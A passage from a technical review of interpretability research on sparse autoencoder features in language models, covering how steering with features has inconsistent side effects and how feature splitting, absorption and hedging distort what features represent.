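A feature needs a $C$ of at least 0.80 to count as having one shared direction. Otherwise, the method checks whether the effects lie along two opposite directions, form a few clusters, or stay within a space of at most eight dimensions.

Hoang and colleagues compared two groups of features. *Value-like* features carry stable information, such as which country a city is in. The researchers selected these with RAVEL, a test of whether an edit can change one fact about a city without changing others. *Pointer-like* features support an operation on whatever the prompt supplies. The researchers identified these with four tasks: copying a word from earlier in a random sequence, looking up a label, applying a rule about made-up words, and translating a word. They kept features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples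 and were consistently active across different prompts.

| Effects across contexts | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka | Pointer-like, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 5 | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| Opposite directions or clusters | 12 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| A few dimensions | 1,078 | 424 | 530 | 3 |
| Diffuse | 1,860 | 277 | 452 | 74 |
| No label | 4,760 | 441 | 759 | 159 |
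| Total | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 | 239 |

The value-like totals leave out features with too few usable contexts, and the pointer-like total counts a feature once for each task it serves. Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features had effects that shared one direction.

The model's performance on the label task depends on the pointer-like features. When Hoang and colleagues removed the nine TopK features selected for that task, accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The effects of the pointer-like features probably vary because the operation has a different result each time. For example, copying "apple" raises the score of a different word than copying "car" does.

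Value-like features more often had some structure, but that structure usually spanned several directions. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a "France" feature might raise the score of "Japan" in one sentence and shift the model towards "Spanish" in another. Side effects measured on one set of prompts may therefore be a poor guide to those on another.

These results count against the premise that later layers respond to the same push in the same way in every context. The residual stream carries the removed vector towards the output in the same direction every time, so most of the variation must come from how later blocks respond to it. But the table probably understates how consistent the effects are. More than half of the features received no label, which is not evidence that their effects are diffuse. The cut-off of 0.80 is also strict. With many contexts, the average of the unit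 vectors has a length of about $\sqrt{C}$, so a feature with a $C$ of 0.6 fails even though this length is 0.77 out of a possible 1. The experiment also covered only one layer of one model, and it removed features, whereas steering often adds them in much larger amounts.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) provides some related evidence for addition. It studied steering vectors computed by averaging the difference in activations between examples with and without a behaviour. The vectors steered better when the individual differences were closer in direction to their average.

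### Input features and output features

Some features have a consistent effect that does not match their label. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish *input features*, which mainly detect a pattern in the text, from *output features*, which mainly make certain words more likely. To tell the two types apart, they first multiply a feature's decoder direction by the model's output word vectors and list the 20 tokens with the highest scores. These are the tokens the feature would promote most if later layers changed nothing.

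The *input score* is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also on this list. For the *output score*, they amplify the feature on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and find the token on the list that the model now ranks highest. The score is

$$S_{\mathrm{out}}=\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

minus the same quantity without steering, where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

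One feature at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but an output score of about 0.000005. Arad and colleagues saw no visible effect when they amplified it moderately, but when they amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When they amplified it at a suitable strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

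The "school" result is a side effect that readers would not expect from the label, but it is easy to understand afterwards. The edit signals to later layers that a certain word has just occurred, so they predict what usually follows that word.

In a sample of 100 features per layer from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, input features dominated the early layers and output features dominated the last third. Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures. Layer 12, where Hoang and colleagues worked, is close to the middle of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, so many of its features may affect the output mainly through computation in later layers.

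Few features had both high input and high output scores, and those that did tended to promote associated words. Amplifying a feature for "contact" made the model repeat "lenses", and one for "missions" produced "statement". Across the sample, amplifying features with higher input scores produced words that more often appear next to the feature's top word in ordinary text. A high output score therefore does not guarantee that steering will produce the labeled concept. The score also measures only efficacy, not changes to other concepts.

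Selecting features by output score improves steering. Arad and colleagues tested this on AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades steered text for the presence of the concept, fluency and adherence to instructions. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised their average score on Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (86%) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (21%). The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to scores published earlier by the benchmark's creators, not to their own unfiltered runs. The filtered averages leave out concepts whose features scored below 0.1.

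Two other results differ on how well similarity between features predicts their effects. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that features close to a probe direction (one fitted to detect the target behaviour) tended to steer about equally well. This suggests that direction is a reasonable guide to efficacy among features near the target. However, in a small preliminary test, Shi and colleagues used groups of three to five features that activated on similar text and promoted similar words, but had different effects. A language model tried to pick the one that steered a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 from the activating text alone. Its score improved to 0.381, still closer to chance than to perfect, when it could also see which later features each candidate connected to.

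### SAE-Targeted Steering

If a feature's label and direction predict its effects poorly, researchers can measure the effects and use those measurements to choose a steering vector. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) developed an early version of this approach, called SAE-Targeted Steering, in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*. They used a Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,384 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

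**Measuring the effects.** They steer the model with a vector and let it write hundreds of short continuations of a prompt, then do the same without steering. They feed both sets of text back through the model up to layer 12, average each feature's activation over all the text, and subtract:

$$\mathbf{y}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{steered}}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered}}[f]$$

Steering with one feature can change which other features are active in the text the model goes on to write, including through effects that build up over several words. For example, one feature activates on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it mostly increased features for digits and for parts of a year. Steering with a feature that activates on "say" increased a feature for "hello".

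Steering with a wedding feature raised the average activation of that feature by 2.35 and of a feature for wedding invitations and venues by 2.42. It also raised the activation of features for visiting family (0.71), female relatives (0.57) and famous couples (0.52). Whether these count as side effects depends on the purpose of the steering, because ordinary writing about weddings mentions family too.

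In an earlier experiment on a Gemma 1 model, Chalnev and colleagues looked for wedding-related features by similarity of effect and by similarity of decoder direction. They found features for marriage, wife and husband with both methods. They found features for the bride and groom, the ceremony, the venue and photography only by effect, and features for parents and siblings only by direction. They chose the members of the group by hand, so this is only an illustration.

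**Fitting a linear map.** They repeat the measurement for 50,000 steering vectors, taken from the decoder of a larger dictionary at the same layer. For each, they choose a strength that raises the model's prediction loss by 0.5, so that a direction that disrupts the model easily gets a smaller push. They then fit

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}=\mathbf{x}M+\mathbf{b}$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is a steering vector of length 1 and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is its estimated effect on all 16,384 features. Column $M_j$ plays much the same role as the gradient in the first-order formula, averaged over many texts and estimated from pushes of realistic size.

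**Solving for a vector.** The aim is to raise feature $j$ and leave the others unchanged. The method uses

$$\mathbf{s}=\frac{M_j}{\|M_j\|}-\frac{M\mathbf{b}}{\|M\mathbf{b}\|}$$

and rescales the result to length 1. The first term is the direction with the largest estimated effect on the target. The second counteracts changes that occur whichever vector is used, mostly in features that are active on a large share of tokens.

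Neither term explicitly penalises effects on related features. Chalnev and colleagues also tried using the pseudoinverse of $M$ to find the vector whose estimated effects come closest to raising the target feature and leaving all others unchanged. This scored much worse, averaging 0.12 against 0.36 for their simpler formula. One likely reason is that a vector with 2,304 components cannot control 16,384 features independently, and trying to do so magnifies errors in the fitted map. Chalnev and colleagues suggest that the simpler formula limits effects on other features indirectly. Directions that disturbed many features received smaller pushes in the training data, so they appear to have smaller effects on the target as well.

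They tested the method on nine topics, including weddings, London and conspiracy theories. GPT-4o mini graded each continuation for whether it was on topic and whether it was coherent, and the final score is the product of the two averages. Soo and colleagues later repeated the comparison and added their own method. It uses a weighted set of features, rather than a single target feature, to distinguish examples of the desired behaviour from examples without it, and passes this set through the same linear map. The table gives the average over the nine topics at the best strength.

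| Steering vector | 2B, Chalnev | 2B, Soo | 9B, Chalnev | 9B, Soo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction of one feature | 0.129 | 0.140 | 0.218 | 0.227 |
| Average difference between examples | 0.217 | 0.220 | 0.253 | 0.273 |
| SAE-Targeted Steering | 0.360 | 0.365 | 0.338 | 0.347 |
| Soo and colleagues' method | – | 0.470 | – | 0.398 |

In the smaller model, SAE-Targeted Steering had a large advantage over decoder directions, and the advantage remained when the experiment was repeated. On London, the targeted vector scored 0.538 and the decoder direction scored 0.006. In the larger model, the simple average difference between examples beat SAE-Targeted Steering on four topics and tied with it on one.

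These scores show that the method produces more of the target concept in coherent text, but not that it has fewer side effects. A continuation about London that also brought in fashion or art would not score lower. At strengths above 160, well beyond the best setting, the model wrote almost entirely about fashion shows and exhibitions in London. A linear map cannot represent this kind of change, because doubling the strength only doubles every estimated effect.

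The correction term may also have inflated the scores. Steering with that term alone raised the coherence grade and filled the text with proper nouns, and Chalnev and colleagues suspect the grader may have given the text a higher grade because of those nouns.

The method can only target features in the dictionary used for the measurements. The 9B model's dictionary had no feature specifically for London, so Chalnev and colleagues combined features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom. Each new layer needs its own set of measurements, which takes a lot of computation. They worked only with base models, which are not trained as assistants, and did not test targets relevant to safety.

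## When one concept is spread over several features

Chalnev and colleagues had to combine several features to steer a model towards London, because their dictionary had no feature for the city itself. Larger dictionaries often have the opposite problem, with several features sharing one concept. *Feature splitting* occurs when a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary trained on the same activations.

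Leask and colleagues describe an early example with base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 512 features for a small language model had one feature for base64 text. A dictionary of 4,096 had three: one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, report a similar split in GPT-2. Their dictionary of 768 features had a single weekday feature, while the one with 49,152 had features for Monday, Tuesday and so on. The weekday feature's direction seemed close to the average of the directions for single days.

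A search for a feature's nearest neighbours can return a "family" whose members don't share a concept. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traced features through three dictionaries of increasing size, trained on astrophysics papers. One feature never split, and its versions had cosine similarities above 0.98 with each other. Another, for luminous blue variables (LBV, a type of star), also recurred at every size, but its nearest neighbours in the largest dictionary included features for Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models (LTB) and Lyman-break galaxies (LBG). These features are highly dissimilar, although their abbreviations look alike.

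### Why training splits concepts

Leask and colleagues explain the incentive with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might learn six features, and a blue square would activate two of them. A larger one might learn all nine combinations, so that a blue square activates only one feature.

If the blue and square directions are perpendicular and have length 1, representing a blue square with two separate features requires an activation of 1 for each, or 2 in total. A single combined feature reproduces the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The combined feature therefore has a lower penalty whether training penalises total activation or the number of active features, even if colour and shape are independent.

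*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes a limit on this splitting. If two attributes can occur separately or together, a dictionary can always reduce the number of active features by learning three mutually exclusive ones: the first attribute alone, the second alone, and both. The paper instead minimises description length, roughly the number of bits needed to record which features are active and how strongly. By that standard, a combined feature is worth having only if the two attributes occur together often enough.

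*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives a more general condition under which training tends to keep features stable, namely that turning one off leaves the range of the others unchanged. Independent concepts meet this condition, but "weekday" and "Monday" do not, since a text that mentions no weekday cannot mention Monday. For such concepts, a dictionary is likely to end up with features that can switch off separately, such as one for each day.

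Some splits don't match any distinction a person would recognise. Shi and colleagues describe one in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must work out which of two named people receives something. A position attribute with only two possible values was spread over at least ten features. Each was active on a small set of prompts with no evident common meaning, and the sets hardly overlapped. Someone searching the feature labels for "position" would probably find none of them.

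The training objective seems to be partly responsible for splitting. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared ordinary dictionaries with ones trained to preserve the model's output. In almost all cases, the output-trained dictionaries had features closer to perpendicular to each other, which the paper takes as a sign of less splitting. This evidence is indirect, because features can have similar directions for reasons other than splitting.

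### Separating new features from finer versions of old ones

A larger dictionary also learns concepts that the smaller one missed. To tell features for these new concepts apart from finer versions of existing features, Leask and colleagues developed *stitching*. They copy one feature at a time from the larger dictionary into the smaller one and measure the change in reconstruction error. The error should fall if the feature carries new information and rise if it is a finer version of an existing feature, because the stitched dictionary then adds the same information twice.

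Testing every combination of features would take too much computation, so they use the decoder cosine as a shortcut. For GPT-2, they call a feature *novel* if its cosine with every feature in the smaller dictionary is at most 0.7, and a *reconstruction* feature otherwise. Bussmann and Leask give the results of adding each of 1,536 features to a dictionary of 768:

| Highest cosine with the smaller dictionary | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
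|---|---|---|
| At most 0.7 (novel) | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 (reconstruction) | 281 | 598 |

Cosine similarity works well for identifying features that add new information, but it is less reliable for identifying finer versions of existing features. Almost a third of the features it classified as reconstruction features still lowered the error. The threshold also depends on the model, and Leask and colleagues had to lower it to 0.4 for the Gemma Scope dictionaries.

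Adding all 657 novel features reduced the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%. Leask and colleagues then replaced groups of old features with their finer counterparts. Most of these swaps raised the error, but nearly all reduced the number of active features, as expected from the coloured-shapes example. Some features in the larger dictionary had high cosine similarity to several features in the smaller one, so the groups did not always form a tree with one parent and several children. This suggests that those features were combinations, like "blue square", rather than subdivisions.

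### Breaking features into parts

If large dictionaries contain features that are combinations, it should be possible to split those features into parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It learned 2,304 parts and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. Besides the features for Albert Einstein and rugby, they decomposed one for the Android operating system, which contained parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

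They also tested whether the parts were meaningful by giving GPT-4o mini descriptions of a feature's parts and asking it to pick that feature's description from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% by chance. The parts closely resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size.

Amplifying a feature amplifies all of its parts. Steering with the Android feature also adds whatever its direction shares with Californian cities, even if the feature activates only on text about Android. The decomposition accounts for only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so almost half of what steering adds remains unexplained. The parts may not be basic units either, since they come from the same kind of training that produced the combinations.

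### Suppressing one feature, amplifying one, editing them all

Suvorikova and colleagues analyse an idealised split in which the narrow features keep the broad feature's direction and divide its occurrences among themselves. If $m$ is the broad feature's average squared activation and $m_i$ is that of narrow feature $i$, then

$$\rho(\text{broad},i)=\sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}$$

where $\rho$ is their joint activation. With seven equally common and equally strong days, each day's feature carries one seventh of the total and has a joint activation of 0.38 with the old weekday feature.

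When the weekday concept is split into one feature per day, zeroing the Monday feature removes the concept from text about Mondays but not from text about other days. If these narrow features overlap, the other days' features preserve part of the concept even in text about Mondays. Undetected features for the same concept are one possible reason why zeroing the evolution feature had no noticeable effect in Farrell and colleagues' experiment.

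In practice, amplifying one day's feature promotes that day more than the others, because its direction contains a part specific to that day as well as a part shared by all weekdays. Suppose the Monday direction has equal, perpendicular parts for "weekday" and "Monday in particular", and the other days follow the same pattern. Adding 5 along the Monday direction adds about 3.5 to each part, so the model produces more weekdays, mainly Mondays. Subtracting 5 lowers the reading for Tuesday by 2.5, because the two directions have a cosine of 0.5. Unlike zeroing, subtracting a fixed amount therefore weakens the other days' features too.

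Pushing each of the seven features by 5 produces a total push of length about 26.5, because their shared parts add up. About 93% of that length lies along the weekday direction, so the group edit mainly targets the broad concept. But the total is more than five times as long as a push on one feature, and when the model rescales the vector, a longer push weakens everything else in it more. Reducing the push on each feature to about 0.94 would bring the total back to 5.

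It is harder to tell which features belong in a real group. Accuracy dropped sharply when Hoang and colleagues removed nine features together, but they note that this does not show that each of the nine is necessary. They also found that some features recur across tasks. A group edit can therefore include features that contribute little to the target concept but matter for other tasks.

Testing features one at a time can understate their combined effect when a concept is split across several of them. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) scores features by how strongly their decoder vectors take part in the model's attention computations. Fewer features passed its tests in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma-2-9B, even though Llama's dictionary was twice as large. The paper suggests one possible explanation is that concepts were split into narrower features, each contributing only a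 scaled-down version of the full signal.

Leask and colleagues tested feature removal with dictionaries of different sizes. They trained a simple classifier for each class in a dataset, removed up to 50 features relevant to one class, and compared the damage to that class's classifier with the damage to the others. On two datasets, removal tended to become less selective as the dictionary grew, though not at every step. Splitting would produce this trend, because 50 features cover less of a concept in a larger dictionary. However, a lower selectivity score could reflect a weaker effect on the target class, more damage to other classes, or both.

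### Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection

Many steering methods rank features by how differently they activate on examples with and without a behaviour, and then keep the top $k$. After a split, some of the useful features may rank too low to be included. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* tries to recover them in four steps:

1. Take the top $2k$ features as a pool.
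2. Go through the pool from the highest rank down, adding each feature to a core set.
3. For each core feature, add its nearest neighbours in the pool by cosine similarity, stopping when the two sets together contain $k$ features.
4. Multiply each neighbour's steering coefficient by its highest cosine with any core feature.

The experiments covered three tasks: answering from a supplied passage when it conflicts with the model's memory, making film reviews more positive, and making text less toxic. They used Gemma-2-2B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-3-12B, with four existing ways of ranking features. The method raised the success rate in 35 of 36 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.50 percentage points, and lowered it by 0.17 points in the other. The average change was about +1.3 points. In a separate comparison on toxicity, replacing the neighbours with random features from the same pool reduced success by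 2.0 to 6.1 points, so similarity is useful for choosing features.

The largest gain, from 80.80% to 85.30%, came from reducing toxicity in Llama-2-7B with features ranked by their difference in average activation. With larger feature sets, this ranking method made the model produce meaningless text, which also scored as non-toxic, so the success rate can be high even when the model is seriously damaged. The researchers used only 100 features to avoid this problem.

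The choice of neighbours is also a concern. In the toxicity task on Gemma-2-2B, a core feature for differing values in relationships had a feature for programming errors as a neighbour, with a cosine of 0.441. Core features for anger and for vulgar sexual language both had a profanity feature as a neighbour, with cosines of only 0.201 and 0.237. On these figures, the weighting in the last step gives the programming feature almost twice the multiplier of the profanity feature. The paper reports success rates and, for two of the tasks, fluency, which changed by less than 0.1. It does not measure damage to related concepts, so its results cannot show whether including more neighbours also caused more side effects.

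### Days, colours and years

Some concepts, such as colour and temperature, vary continuously and have no natural division into a set number of pieces. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined such concepts at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. The model's vectors for days of the week form a cycle, and those for colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface organised by hue and lightness. Bhalla and colleagues call these curved shapes *manifolds*.

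A dictionary can represent a manifold in different ways. In *capture*, the same small group of features is active for every value, and their relative strengths give the position on the manifold. In *tiling*, different features cover different regions, such as one feature for each day of the week. Tiling becomes *dilution* when many redundant features overlap and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

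Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of dictionary on the Llama activations and found dilution. Adding features kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold well after the features outnumbered the dimensions it occupied. Among the features for calendar years, some tracked the last digit and were active for one year in every ten, while others carried information about the decade. Suppressing a last-digit feature to remove one year would therefore also affect the years with the same last digit in other decades.

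Bhalla and colleagues argue that steering with a single feature is often ineffective or brittle because it pushes the vector off the manifold. For example, in a simplified version of the weekday cycle, the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, so Thursday is about 154° from Monday. Starting from Monday, a push of 1 in the Thursday direction gives a point whose angle is halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, at only 0.45 of the normal radius. A push of 3 ends near Thursday's angle, but at 2.1 times the radius. No push in this direction reaches Thursday itself, because the edit must also subtract the Monday vector. When Bhalla and colleagues instead moved the model's vector from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the output probabilities changed smoothly.

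To edit all the tiles together, one must first find them, and cosine similarity may not help. Bhalla and colleagues took the three most relevant features for each of colours, days and temperature, and tried to recover the three groups. Cosine similarity between decoder directions failed to do so. A statistical model of which features are on or off together worked better, after allowing for how often each feature is active and for the influence of the others. Features that tile one manifold can stand out in such a model because they almost never activate together. The comparison involved only nine features, but it suggests that a method like Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection, which searches for features with similar directions, could miss much of a tiled concept.

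### Useful detail or a defect?

Splitting clearly helps when someone wants a narrow edit. Amplifying a general weekday feature to make a model write about Mondays also promotes the other days. *Interpretability as Compression* treats a split as desirable when it introduces a new conceptual distinction. The separate features for letters and digits in base64 meet that standard, but the ten position features in GPT-2 do not seem to.

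Suppressing a concept is risky even when it is split into meaningful features, because missing one of them can leave the concept in place. A researcher who wants to remove "weekday" may do better with the single feature from the small dictionary, whose direction is close to the average of the directions for the individual days. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one to suit the task.

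A small dictionary misses some features, however, as the 657 novel features show. Bussmann and Leask tried to cover more while keeping the features coarse by collecting only the novel features from a series of dictionaries. Their combined dictionary of 40,214 features reconstructed GPT-2's activations better than an ordinary one with 98,304. Part of the improvement came from using more features at once. A combined dictionary of 10,485 features had about 110 active per token, compared with 44 in an ordinary dictionary of 12,288. They did not test whether steering with the combined dictionaries causes fewer side effects.

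## When a feature carries part of another concept

When a feature splits into more specific ones, the general feature sometimes remains but stops activating on some of the cases it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this *absorption* in *A is for Absorption* (2024). In a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, they found a feature that activates on most words starting with S but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" activates instead, and its decoder direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. Zeroing the S feature therefore has no effect on "short", and zeroing the "short" feature also removes the information that the word starts with S.

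### A letter and a word

Suppose a model represents "starts with D" with the direction $\mathbf{p}$ and "dog" with the direction $\mathbf{k}$, where $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{k}$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The token "dog" then has the vector $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{k}$. The token "dish", which also starts with D, has the vector $\mathbf{p}$ if we ignore everything else the model represents about it.

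The intended dictionary has one feature along $\mathbf{p}$ and one along $\mathbf{k}$, and both have an activation of 1 on "dog". An absorbing dictionary has one feature along $\mathbf{p}$ that is inactive on "dog", and another along $(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{k})/\sqrt2$ that activates only on "dog", at √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct both words exactly, but the absorbing one has the lower penalty on "dog" because it uses one active feature instead of two, which is also why the penalty favours a combined "blue square" feature.

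A dictionary that learns a feature for "blue square" still needs other features for blue circles and red squares, whereas absorption requires no extra features. The word "dog" always starts with D, so a feature that combines "dog" with "starts with D" can replace the one for "dog".

The D feature does not activate on "dog" because its encoder vector is $\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{k}$, which has an inner product of 1 with "dish" and 1 − 1 = 0 with "dog". Its decoder direction is still $\mathbf{p}$. The dog feature has the opposite asymmetry, since its encoder depends only on $\mathbf{k}$, while its decoder adds both $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{k}$.

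Chanin and colleagues prove that training also favours every step towards this arrangement. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), with $\mathbf{p}-\delta\mathbf{k}$ as the D feature's encoder vector and $\mathbf{k}+\delta\mathbf{p}$ as the vector that the dog feature writes. The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. If the penalty takes the length of decoder vectors into account, as it did for Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries, the cost of the token "dog" is

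$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. (In the published proof the penalty ignores decoder length, and the cost falls from 2 to 1.)

The next table shows how much of each concept remains in the two words after an edit that uses the absorbing dictionary.

| Edit | "dish": D / dog | "dog": D / dog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Zero the D feature | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
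| Subtract 1 along the D feature | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Zero the dog feature | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Add 5 along the dog feature | 4.5 / 3.5 | 4.5 / 4.5 |

Zeroing the D feature doesn't affect "dog" because the feature is inactive there. Farrell and colleagues' preferred method for unlearning, which clamps a feature to a negative value only where it is active, would miss "dog" for the same reason. Subtracting a fixed amount of the D feature's decoder direction works on both words because that direction carries only the letter. Zeroing the dog feature removes both the animal and the letter, and adding its direction strengthens both equally.

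The two features have a cosine similarity of 0.71 but are never active together, so a search for neighbours would find the pair by comparing directions but not by looking for joint activation.

Whether the extra push counts as a side effect depends on the parent concept. In Park and colleagues' theory, the vector for "dog" already contains the whole vector for "animal", so it would not be a defect if amplifying a "dog" feature also amplified an absorbed animal direction. But someone who amplifies "dog" presumably does not want more words starting with D.

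*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for a different outcome, in which one feature for a parent concept such as "fruit" replaces the separate features for apples, bananas and pears.

### First letters in Gemma-2-2B

Chanin and colleagues first checked their explanation on artificial data with four concepts whose directions were at right angles. When the concepts occurred independently, a dictionary of four features recovered them perfectly. When one concept occurred only together with another, the dictionary learned the absorbing solution for that pair and still recovered the other two.

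For real dictionaries, they used first letters, since every word has one indisputable answer. They gave Gemma-2-2B examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and asked for the first letter of a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations at that word. They then compared how well the probe and the dictionary feature with the most similar encoder vector detected the letter. They repeated this for the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 features.

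None of the dictionaries matched the probes. In dictionaries with few active features per token, the letter features were rarely wrong when they activated but missed many words. They missed fewer words in dictionaries with many active features per token, but activated on more wrong ones.

The S feature that fails to activate on "short" comes from layer 3. The "short" feature has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the S feature's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of the S direction as the S feature would have. Zeroing the "short" feature lowered the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6 points. No other feature had an effect as large as 0.5. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the "short" feature's decoder vector and repeated the test, the effect disappeared,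 which is good evidence that the S component caused it.

The toy case exaggerates the risk of amplifying an absorbing feature. Absorbing features typically had cosines of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. At 0.12, adding 5 along the "short" direction adds only 0.6 along the S direction, compared with 3.5 along $\mathbf{p}$ in the toy case. Zeroing the feature is as damaging as in the toy case, because it removes the feature's whole contribution, and the feature is very active on "short". So in this example, absorption is a greater danger when removing a concept than when adding a modest amount of one.

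### Counting absorbed words

A letter feature can also miss words because of ordinary splitting. One dictionary had separate features for words starting with capital L and small l, which together covered the letter well. To tell whether splitting is the cause, Chanin and colleagues train a classifier on the best single feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. If another feature raises the classifier's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split. The second L feature raised the score by about 0.08, and further features added less than 0.01 each.

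They then look for words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of a letter's split features activate. For each word, they estimate how much zeroing each active feature would affect the model's answer. The word counts as absorbed if the largest effect exceeds the second largest by at least 1.0 and the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The *absorption rate* is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly.

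Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including those trained during the study for small Qwen and Llama models. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones, and it varied widely between letters. Splitting also became more common as sparsity increased. Changing the size or sparsity of a dictionary reduced absorption but did not eliminate it.

These rates are probably too low. The method counts a word only if a single feature dominates and the letter's own features don't activate at all, so it misses partial absorption. In the artificial data, letting the parent concept vary in strength was enough to produce partial absorption. With both concepts at full strength, the parent's feature activated at 0.22 instead of 1. Even when the hierarchy was not strict and the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's feature dropped to 0.67 in examples with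 both. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to the end of the prompt, so zeroing features at the word itself has little effect.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, revised the measure to address these problems. They no longer zero anything. If $\mathbf{w}$ is the probe's direction at length 1, feature $i$ contributes $f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}$ to it. On words where the letter's main features supply less of this direction than the model's own vector contains, the score is

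$$\frac{\sum_{i\in \text{absorbing}} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}}{\sum_{i\in \text{absorbing}} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}+\sum_{i\in \text{main}} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}}$$

It is zero on other words. In the toy case with $\mathbf{w}=\mathbf{p}$, the D feature contributes $1-\delta$ on "dog" and the dog feature contributes $\delta$, so the score is $\delta$. The revised measure therefore captures partial absorption and absorption shared among several features, and it works at any layer. But it may overcount absorption, because the published settings count any other feature with a positive contribution as absorbing, which could include small chance overlaps.

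Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features each. Absorption worsened as dictionaries grew in every design, though only slightly in the Matryoshka autoencoder.

### Dictionaries that are too small

Larger dictionaries may absorb more, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that small ones have a different defect, which they call *hedging*. When a dictionary has too few features to give each concept its own, a feature for one concept also includes part of any correlated concept that lacks one.

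In the simplest example, a dictionary has a single feature for two concepts, a parent with direction $\mathbf{p}$ and a child with direction $\mathbf{k}$. The parent is present in 25% of examples, and the child is present in a fifth of those. A feature along $\mathbf{p}$ alone misses the child, for an average squared error of 0.05. Ignoring the offset and the sparsity penalty, the best single direction is $\mathbf{p}+0.24\,\mathbf{k}$, scaled to length 1, which reduces the error to 0.038. The trained feature was close to this, with a child component about a quarter the size of the parent's. A push of 5 along the trained feature would add about 1.1 along the child's direction.

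The reconstruction term of the loss causes hedging, whereas the sparsity term causes absorption. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent hedging between a parent and child, because the mixed feature activates no more often than a clean one. Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. If two concepts occur together less often than chance would predict, the feature for one acquires a negative component of the other, so amplifying that feature would suppress the second concept. Unlike absorption, hedging distorts the general feature's decoder direction, so even adding a fixed amount of that direction has side effects.

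To look for hedging in real dictionaries, they added 64 new features to a trained dictionary and continued training. If an old feature had been carrying part of a concept that now has its own feature, the old feature's decoder direction should lose that concept's component. They measured how far the old directions moved within the space of the new features and subtracted the movement expected within a random space of the same size. For Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much more severe in dictionaries with 4,096 features or fewer, but it still occurred at 65,536, the largest size they tried. In one case they added a single feature, which learned to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that changed most responded to "rel", an attribute used mainly to link to style sheets.

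### Dictionaries that are too sparse

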